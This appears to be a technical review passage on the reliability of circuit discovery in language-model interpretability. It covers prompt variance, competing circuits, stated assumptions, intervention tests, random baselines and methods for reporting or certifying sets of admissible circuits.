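Better estimates can also reduce the noise. The standard approximation changes the input gradually from a corrupted sentence to the original and gives every stage equal weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weight each stage by how much the connection's activation changes during it. They applied both methods to four samples of 1,000 prompts each, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, the circuits from their method overlapped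 at least as much as those from the standard one and were about equally faithful.

Faithfulness scores for single prompts also vary, but Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it becomes unstable when the full model's effect is close to zero. If a circuit's effect exceeds the full model's by 0.1, the score is 1.1 when the full model's effect is 1, but 3 when it is 0.05.

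### Is there one circuit per task?

Averaging over more prompts is less helpful if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the wording of the prompt, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on wording in two other tasks and in a Pythia model.

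Finding different circuits for different prompts is not true multiplicity, because the circuits are not competing explanations. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can word the task in endless ways. That would follow if the model used a different mechanism for each wording, but low overlap between circuits does not prove that it does.

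Circuits for different tasks can also share many components. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for indirect object identification and a circuit for naming the colours of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads (Merullo and colleagues, 2024, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues). Finding a component in a task's circuit therefore does not show that the component is specific to that task.

Yavuz found neurons that mattered for a task without carrying information about any particular question. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The neurons from the two-step questions were more specific,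 and had at most about an eighth of their usual effect when Yavuz tried them on other two-step questions.

### Different circuits that work interchangeably

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested directly whether different circuits do different things. In their main task, the prompt contains five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They made four versions of the task, each with words from one frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth version that mixed the bands. For each version, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC with each set on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

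In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. The frequency of the words made a real but small difference, and most of the variation came from repeating the search. The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered:

- They took the connections that appeared in only one version's circuits and added them to the connections that all five versions shared. This raised accuracy on the other versions 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
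- They tested circuits on prompts from a different draw of the same band. Average accuracy was between 99% and 102% of its usual level, although in the largest model as few as 21% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band.
- They copied the full model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time.

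The last test is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the circuits. The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow two rules, one that copied a word from the prompt and one that looked up a memorised answer. They then used ablation to check whether the rules relied on different components. In all six networks where ablation confirmed this, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

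This is good evidence that the circuits for this task are interchangeable. A second task, matching verbs to their subjects, gave similar results in the tests the researchers repeated. But each task used a fixed sentence pattern, so the study does not show whether the two groups of circuits Wu and colleagues found are interchangeable. It also covers only one family of models. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with several independent routes inside the model but do not prove that such routes exist. Testing this would require ablating several circuits at once.

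They also found that many studies give circuits overly generous scores by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, rather than only the connections the search selected. When they scored the connections shared by all versions this way, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Different methods, different statements

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Mahale ran a multiverse analysis that varied seven choices: how to score connections, what type of ablation to use, where to get the replacement activations, how to evaluate the circuit, what threshold to set, how to word the prompts and which prompts to sample. All the options came from published software.

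Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement (41%) was that the circuit mainly used early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it mainly used late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

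Circuit size explains a lot of this. The threshold rule selected circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can contain at most 0.1% of the connections in a circuit of 10,000. About 18% of all pairs combined these two sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Using a single evaluation metric without controlling for size lowered the rate only to 59%.

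### Why the last two studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out the same computation. Mahale considered this as an objection and rejected it for GPT-2, because the circuits were "functionally uncorrelated". The two studies varied different things, but their measurements of function are more similar than their conclusions:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
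|---|---|---|
| What changed between circuits | Words and samples of prompts | Seven choices of method |
| Circuit accuracy | About 80% to 97% in the four larger models | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Prompts on which two circuits were both right or both wrong | 78% to 93% in the four larger models | 60% overall, 52% to 92% depending on size |
| Cohen's kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 overall, at most 0.047 at any size |

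*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, and kappa is 0. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every prompt, and kappa is 1. Kappa measures whether the circuits fail on the same prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 99% of prompts could have a kappa of 0 and still agree on 98% of them, which would make the circuits interchangeable for most purposes.

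A kappa near zero is therefore weak evidence that circuits are not interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that circuits from the same band worked equally well on each other's prompts. Mahale's most accurate circuits look similar, with agreement of up to 92% and a kappa below 0.05.

The overall agreement of 60% is low mainly because the study includes many poor circuits. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on just 51% of prompts. If a right answer means ranking the correct name above the other one, as is usual for this task, guessing would score 50%. Results from circuits that can't do the task are not evidence about whether the working circuits are interchangeable.

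High agreement would not prove that two circuits share a mechanism either, since all 85 perfect exclusive-or circuits agree on every input. The stronger evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues comes from exchanging connections and internal states between conditions, which Mahale did not do. Repeating those tests on Mahale's more accurate circuits, and comparing only circuits of similar size, would help settle the disagreement.

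Mahale's main finding does not depend on how we interpret kappa. Changing the method can change what is being measured as well as the result. One evaluation metric gives higher scores to circuits that work by themselves, and another to circuits whose removal does the most damage. In a model with backup components, these could be different circuits even with unlimited prompts. Any claim about where a behaviour is located therefore needs to name the method used. The 73.2% figure comes from one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on a Pythia model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

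## Narrowing the candidates: stated assumptions and stronger interventions

When several circuits explain the same behaviour, researchers can rule some out by adding an assumption or running a more demanding experiment. Both require a claim precise enough to test. Joshi and colleagues propose that every claim about a model's internals should specify its estimand (the quantity being estimated), its class of interventions and its equivalence class. The class of interventions is the kind of change the researchers made to the model, such as setting attention heads to zero. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that researchers cannot tell apart using those changes.

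Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so someone without a magnet can't tell them apart.

Small details of an intervention can affect its results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how ablation experiments differ. In a summary of the paper, they report that the faithfulness of three published circuits depended heavily on such details. When they used a more precise method, two of the circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, were much less faithful than previously reported.

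### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines to help with a harmful request. They divide questions about it into the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
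| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, would a certain change have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

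Association is not enough because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the question in the table, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the activations overwritten, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment. Their view is more convincing for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had classified the request as harmful. To answer that, a researcher first has to decide which change in the activations counts as classifying a request as harmful.

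In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might report a patching experiment and describe the result as "the" circuit, although patching does not show that the circuit is necessary or unique. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which the field may use only by convention.

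### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching. They are easier to understand with the earlier sentence about Anna, Tom and the keys:

| Assumption | What it means here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | The circuit includes every route by which the names affect the answer | Another route also produces "Anna" |
| Pathway exclusivity | Patching does not switch on a route that is normally idle | The patched value activates such a route |
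| Metric sufficiency | Preferring "Anna" to "Tom" captures the behaviour of interest | The model prefers "Anna" to "Tom" but ranks "them" above both |

Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim, without separately explaining why a high score would identify the mechanism. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

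In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions, so this is only weak evidence that the papers lacked one. The coders also often disagreed about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same code to 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.26).

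Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But the disagreement could also mean that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts contain too little information. The first audit is better evidence, but only one person coded the ten papers, and they were not a random sample, so it does not show how common the omission is.

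They propose that authors should:

1. Say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim.
2. If they are, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

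Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate. They point out that stating assumptions has not ended disputes in economics, but it lets critics challenge a particular assumption. It can also suggest which experiment to run next. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found nearly separate circuits, which is already a reason to doubt completeness.

### What interventions add to outputs

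Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show how interventions can resolve a tie. In their example, the input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit keeps some of the components and holds the others at zero, even when someone tries to set them to 1:

| | Output if X = 0 | Output if X = 1 | X = 0, set A to 1 | X = 0, set B to 1 |
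|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outputs alone rule out only the empty circuit. Preferring the smallest remaining circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, which play identical roles in the network. The interventions in the last two columns rule out both of these circuits and leave the one that contains A and B together.

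If at least one candidate matches every result, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. In this example we knew which interventions would separate the candidates, but in a large network we usually don't.

The highest-scoring circuit here is also the whole network, because a circuit fails if it omits any component that could affect the output. Requiring a circuit to predict the effects of every possible intervention might therefore rule out any circuit much smaller than the full model. Researchers who want a short explanation have to choose which interventions it should cover.

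### Swapping the circuit and its surroundings

The blog series *Which Circuit is it?* compares these kinds of evidence in a small network trained to compute exclusive-or. Several circuits gave the right answer for all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs, or making them ten times larger, did not clearly separate the best two circuits. When the experimenters retrained the network without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on inputs outside the normal range.

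The experimenters then overwrote individual neurons. One of the two leading circuits tracked the full network slightly better than the other when neurons inside the circuit were set to normal values. Extreme values were less useful for telling the candidates apart. Most candidates passed when the extreme values were applied inside the circuit, probably because the neurons had reached the flat part of their response curve, and every candidate failed when they were applied outside it.

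The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the circuit as one unit and the rest of the network as another. The experimenters ran the network on an original input and a contrasting one, then copied one unit's values between the runs:

| Test | Values copied | Into the run on | Result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's, from the original input | The contrasting input | The original answer returns |
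| Necessity | The circuit's, from the contrasting input | The original input | The original answer disappears |
| Completeness | The rest's, from the original input | The contrasting input | The original answer does not return |
| Independence | The rest's, from the contrasting input | The original input | The original answer remains |

Sufficiency and independence are different tests, although both combine the original circuit with contrasting surroundings. In ordinary patching, the network recalculates everything that the experimenters do not overwrite, so changing the surroundings can also change values inside the circuit.

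Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one had the highest score for both completeness and independence, the same one that had done slightly better in the earlier interventions. However, this result only selected a set of neurons, and several versions with different connections between them still had identical scores. Even in this tiny network, the strongest tests left more than one circuit.

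### Why flexible maps can match any algorithm

Researchers can start with an algorithm rather than a circuit and look for its intermediate steps in the network, as Méloux and colleagues did for exclusive-or. They then copy the activations for a step from one input's run into another's. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of the resulting outputs that match the algorithm's prediction.

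A step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use a reversible map to rewrite the activations in new coordinates, copy some of those coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. They usually train the map to maximize the accuracy, and usually allow only linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

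- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in each layer.
- Some setting of each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can recover which inputs the copied values came from and output activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. This resembles nonlinear independent component analysis, where allowing any smooth, invertible function also makes the sources unidentifiable.

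Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps for indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only intermediate step was to check whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. Those random models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them, and the maps must have supplied the missing computation.

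A sufficiently complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify concluding from this that the model encodes the step linearly, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

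The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that map or that the map will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. Testing on new names therefore helps guard against maps that memorise.

The restriction to linear maps is an identifying assumption, and other research suggests that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Researchers should have a reason for the restriction beyond getting a definite answer; Koopmans and Reiersøl gave economists the same warning. Reporting accuracy at several levels of map complexity would show how much the result depends on the restriction.

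### Comparing with random networks

A method that finds an algorithm in an untrained network can't be relied on to find one in a trained network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis showed apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it included many statistical tests and didn't correct for their number.

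Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend applying the same interpretability method to networks with the same design but random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

They tried this with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

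The other layers can still contain information about grammar. Much of this information comes from the words themselves and survives even random processing, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add. Other baselines test different things, such as resetting a single block of layers to see whether that block's training matters.

Researchers can't use a random baseline to choose between two circuits in a trained network if both score far better than chance. The baseline is most useful as a first check, before they ask which of the remaining explanations is right.

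### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether two models work the same way. If a small model and a large one do, studying the small one may be enough. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test for this that does not require a description of the algorithm.

They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation the same. They then check whether activations are more similar between two variants of the same model than between a variant of one model and the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.

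Each round makes this comparison twice, once for each model. If s is the number of times that variants of the same model were at least as similar, over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models work in the same way, the comparisons should go each way about half the time. Then s is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

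Sun and Toneva tested this by making 100 networks for each of six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting ones.

For indirect object identification, average congruity was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, models in the same family share a design and training data, which could also make their activations similar. The method also needs a circuit for each language model to make variants, so a wrong or incomplete circuit could affect the result.

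### The advantage of unlimited interventions, and its limit

Anyone with a network's weights can set any internal variable to any value and rerun the same input, and can build as many random networks as they need for comparison. Economists can't set the price of a crop and rerun the season, and biologists can control only some of the substances in a cell. Some assumptions that would be untestable in economics can therefore be tested in a neural network.

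But an intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose one neuron, u, is +1 when a sentence is positive and −1 when it is negative, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another neuron, w, is always 0, though changing it would change the output. The network computes its answer some other way.

A researcher looking for a useful direction in the activations might choose one that gives u and w equal weight. Patching along this direction from a positive sentence into a negative one changes (u, w) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because w is now 1, so the direction seems to carry the network's classification of the sentence, even though neither neuron does so in normal use.

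Patching u and w separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch has any effect. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and others (2024), who found that patching a plausible direction can produce such illusions.

Stronger interventions can rule out more candidates, but they may also reject a circuit for failing to predict states that the network never enters. White and colleagues found a similar problem in cell biology, where experiments designed to determine every parameter made previously negligible details important. An explanation of normal behaviour should be tested mainly with interventions that use values from real inputs. More extreme interventions may be relevant for predicting what an attacker could make the model do.

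### Does the explanation need to be unique?

Some researchers think the search for a single correct explanation is unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach that Nanda and others proposed in 2025, which judges interpretability by its success on tasks chosen to represent a larger goal. Researchers have succeeded in making models refuse requests by adding a direction to their activations, and in using concepts from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play.

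Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that became unreliable when the data changed. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues are sympathetic to the pragmatic view but point out that practical benchmarks also need random baselines and measures of uncertainty.

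The reply does not show that every use needs a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Steering a model may only require identifying a group of related concepts together, while editing a particular piece of knowledge may require separating them.

As with the winter shelter, the choice between the remaining candidates matters only if they lead to different decisions. In the network with components A and B, either single-component circuit is enough to predict the output. But if the behaviour were dangerous and someone removed only A, B would still produce it.

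## Building and reporting a set of admissible circuits

When several circuits survive every test that a researcher can run, the result to report is the whole set. A circuit is *admissible* if it meets all the criteria fixed in advance, such as a faithfulness threshold and a size limit. Building the set takes five steps:

1. Fix the behaviour, the estimand, the intervention and the thresholds.
2. Search for circuits that meet the thresholds but differ from those already found.
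3. Merge circuits that function alike.
4. Report what all the circuits share, what varies, and the range of the estimand.
5. Tighten the thresholds and show how the set shrinks.

### Fixing the behaviour and the intervention

A collection of prompts that looks like one task may contain several. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed addition prompts with prompts about remembering which object is in which box, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box prompts, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a search on an even mixture of the prompts returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only those two scores could not tell that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

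The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. The researchers therefore suggest grouping prompts by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. Without this step, a researcher could find circuits that handle different kinds of prompt, like those that Wu and colleagues found, and mistake them for rival explanations of the same behaviour.

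The choice of intervention also affects which components look important. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, studied how GPT-2 small completes factual sentences such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When they replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its value from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival, the right answer fell from first to 95th. A score based on such replacements ranked this layer first among 24 groups of components, but a score based on setting outputs to zero ranked it ninth.

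Researchers must also decide whether to let the rest of the network adjust when they patch a component. In the indirect object identification circuit, *Slaying the Hydra* reports an effect of 0.14 for patching the main heads and 0.74 for patching their backups, which makes the backups look more important. When the researchers also held random selections of later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

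### An invented example

Suppose a network with six components, A to F, completes sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. We want to know how much the behaviour depends on A. A circuit is admissible if it has at most three components and a faithfulness of at least 0.80 when we patch all the others. The estimand is how much faithfulness the circuit loses if we patch A as well. A search finds five circuits:

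| Circuit | Faithfulness | Loss if we also patch A |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ABD | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| ACE | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ADE | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ABF | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A is in all five circuits and B is in three. The loss ranges from 0.40 to 0.80. These results are not enough to conclude that A is necessary.

We then repeat the search with a penalty for using A, like the one Chen and colleagues used in GPT-2, and find BDF, which scores 0.81. A is therefore not necessary, and the loss now ranges from 0 to 0.80.

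A is still in five of the six circuits, but that proportion depends on where we searched, so it is not the probability that the network relies on A. If we had penalised A from the start, we might have found several circuits without it.

### Merging circuits that function alike

ABC and ABD differ only in whether they use C or D, and so do ACE and ADE. If C and D do the same job, we can shorten the list by writing "C or D". We need to test whether they do, because Mahale found that circuits for one task were not always interchangeable.

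Bayat Makou and colleagues used two suitable tests: running each circuit on the other's prompts, and exchanging internal states between prompts. A study should also report the smallest difference it could have detected. Their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Merging can also suggest new circuits to test. If C can always replace D, then BCF should work as well as BDF. If BCF scores only 0.45, C and D are interchangeable alongside A but not alongside B and F. We can then merge ABC with ABD, and ACE with ADE, but must list BDF separately.

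Whether to merge two circuits also depends on the estimand. If they produce the same output on every prompt but only one of them uses A, they are still different for a question about A.

### Choosing and tightening the thresholds

Rai and colleagues note that researchers generally require a faithfulness of at least 80%. This is a convention, so it's important to show what happens at other values:

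| Requirement, with at most three components | Circuits found | In all of them | Loss if we also patch A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of at least 0.80 | ABC, ABD, ABF, ACE, ADE, BDF | None | 0 to 0.80 |
| At least 0.85 | ABC, ABD, ACE, ADE | A | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| At least 0.90 | ABC, ABD, ACE | A | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| At least 0.95 | ABC | A, B, C | 0.60 |
| At least 0.80, and patching the circuit removes at least half the behaviour | ABC, ABD, ABF, ADE | A | 0.40 to 0.75 |

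With a threshold of 0.85, A is again in every circuit found. Anyone who says A is necessary must therefore explain why a circuit that scores 0.81 should be excluded.

The scores are also estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.02, we cannot tell whether BDF's true score is above or below 0.80. If it is 0.81, we would need about 11 times as many prompts to be reasonably sure that it passes. Until then, we should keep BDF in the set when checking whether all admissible circuits contain A, because wrongly excluding it would make that claim look true. We would need a clearer result before claiming that an admissible circuit without A exists.

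The last row requires a high score on what *Slaying the Hydra* calls *kill*, the share of the behaviour that disappears when we patch only the circuit. It equals one minus the faithfulness of the remaining components. A high score is good evidence that the intact network relies on the circuit. But when we patch ACE, the remaining components, BDF, still produce most of the behaviour, so ACE scores only 0.19. BDF scores 0.10 for the same reason. Requiring a high kill score therefore removes both circuits and makes A look necessary again. If a network has two separate ways to produce a behaviour, this requirement can exclude both, so it is better to report the score than to use it to filter the set.

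Patching a circuit may also damage other abilities. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore proposes a second measure, *net*, which subtracts the average damage to performance on other tasks. Like *kill*, *net* describes a circuit but does not rule out others.

### Why a search gives an inner set

The bounds that economists calculate are usually outer sets, so an incomplete calculation makes them too wide. A circuit search that stops early or always looks in the same places instead returns an inner set, which is missing some of the admissible circuits.

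"Every circuit found contains A" is therefore a weaker claim than "every admissible circuit contains A". Similarly, the range of the estimand over the circuits found may be narrower than its range over all admissible circuits. The first search gave an interval from 0.40 to 0.80, but 0.40 was not a lower bound because the smallest loss was 0.

An inner set is enough for some conclusions. One admissible circuit without A proves that A is not in all of them, and two different admissible circuits prove that the explanation is not unique. But to show that all admissible circuits have something in common, we need evidence about the circuits the search did not find.

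If a search designed to avoid A fails, that provides some evidence, but how much depends on how good the search is. One way to test the search is to run it on a problem small enough to check completely and count how many of the known solutions it finds, as Heile and colleagues did with decision trees.

### Exhaustive search in small groups

Six components form only 41 circuits of one to three components, so we could test them all. To check whether A is necessary, we would need to test only the 25 that omit it. Testing every circuit soon becomes impossible as networks grow. There are more than 75 billion ways to choose ten components from 60, and more than five trillion ways to choose three of GPT-2 small's connections.

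Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that better algorithms are unlikely to solve this problem in general. They studied networks made of layers of simple neurons, and treated each neuron as a component:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
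| Do the same for all possible inputs | Harder still, under standard assumptions |
| Count such circuits for one input | #P-complete, so at least as hard as finding one |
| Find a few neurons such that every working circuit contains at least one of them | NP-hard, and hard even to approximate |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it cannot lose | Fast for one input |

Using shallow networks does not make the first four problems easy.

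However, these results are about the worst case, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate the problem for a single input into a standard logic problem, for which existing software often works well.

The last problem in the table is easy because only one neuron in the circuit has to matter, and the rest may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, is well suited to this kind of problem.

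A more useful exception applies to small groups of components. Researchers can choose a group and check whether the network's output on a given input survives the removal of any few of its members. The computing time grows steeply with the size of the group but much more slowly with the size of the network, so this is practical for groups as small as the 12 neurons that Yavuz tested. Any conclusion applies only to that group, with the rest of the network left in place.

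### Proving that no other circuit exists

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a way to narrow down the set of admissible circuits by finding *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of components of which every working circuit must include at least one. If the criterion is *monotone*, meaning that adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single run can prove that a group is a blocking set. We remove the group from the full network, and if the rest of the network fails, any smaller part of it must fail too.

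In the example, the first group to try is A by itself. If BCDEF had failed, A would have been in every admissible circuit, and we would not have needed the second search. BCDEF works, because it contains BDF. Now suppose the criterion is monotone and we remove four pairs:

| Removed | What remains | Result | Every admissible circuit therefore contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | CDEF | Fails | A or B |
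| A and D | BCEF | Fails | A or D |
| A and F | BCDE | Fails | A or F |
| B and E | ACDF | Fails | B or E |

Only ten circuits with at most three components meet all four conditions: the six we have already found, plus ABE, AEF, AB and AE. These ten are an outer set. If we test ABE and AEF and both fail, AB and AE must also fail because they are parts of ABE, and the list of six is complete. We can also say that every admissible circuit contains A or B. This is less than we hoped to show about A, but it no longer depends on how well we searched.

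Ordinary faithfulness scores are often not monotone, because some components work against the behaviour. Hadad and colleagues designed a criterion that is. The circuit's output must stay close to the full network's for every value that the other components could take, across a continuous range of inputs. Adding a component to the circuit replaces all its possible values with the one it actually takes, which was already among them. (The proof requires that values from different inputs can occur together.)

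Hadad and colleagues used network verification software to check a criterion of this kind in small image classifiers. They also compared circuits tested only on sampled inputs with circuits verified over a range of inputs. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sample-tested circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful across the whole range. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for a sample-tested circuit. Current verification software cannot handle the largest language models. For those models, the monotone criterion is mainly a reason to run the removal tests, which then provide evidence but not proof.

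### Certificates and averages

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which is available for GPT-2. They delete examples at random, run an existing search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. If more than a fraction τ of the runs include a component, it goes into the circuit. If more than τ exclude it, it stays out, and otherwise the method makes no decision. With 99.9% confidence, each decision would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

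r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. For their image classifiers, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, so r = 1, and the guarantee covers a change to one example. They also report radii of up to 59 for larger collections, which requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in each run.

The method removes much of the noise caused by the choice of prompts. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than an ordinary one with the same perfect accuracy. Because the runs share computations, 1,000 of them took about 2.4 times as long as one.

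The results for images are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified circuits classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. But a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would have scored 100% on this test, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the circuits are faithful to the full network.

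The certificate shows that the same search would make the same decision again, but not that every admissible circuit contains the component. A search that kept A whenever possible would include it in all 1,000 runs and never find BDF, an admissible circuit without A.

Voting can also produce a circuit that does not work. Only A and B appear in more than half of the example's first five circuits, so a majority vote gives AB, which fails. The safest option is to test the combined circuit as a new circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for their copying task and found that, in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

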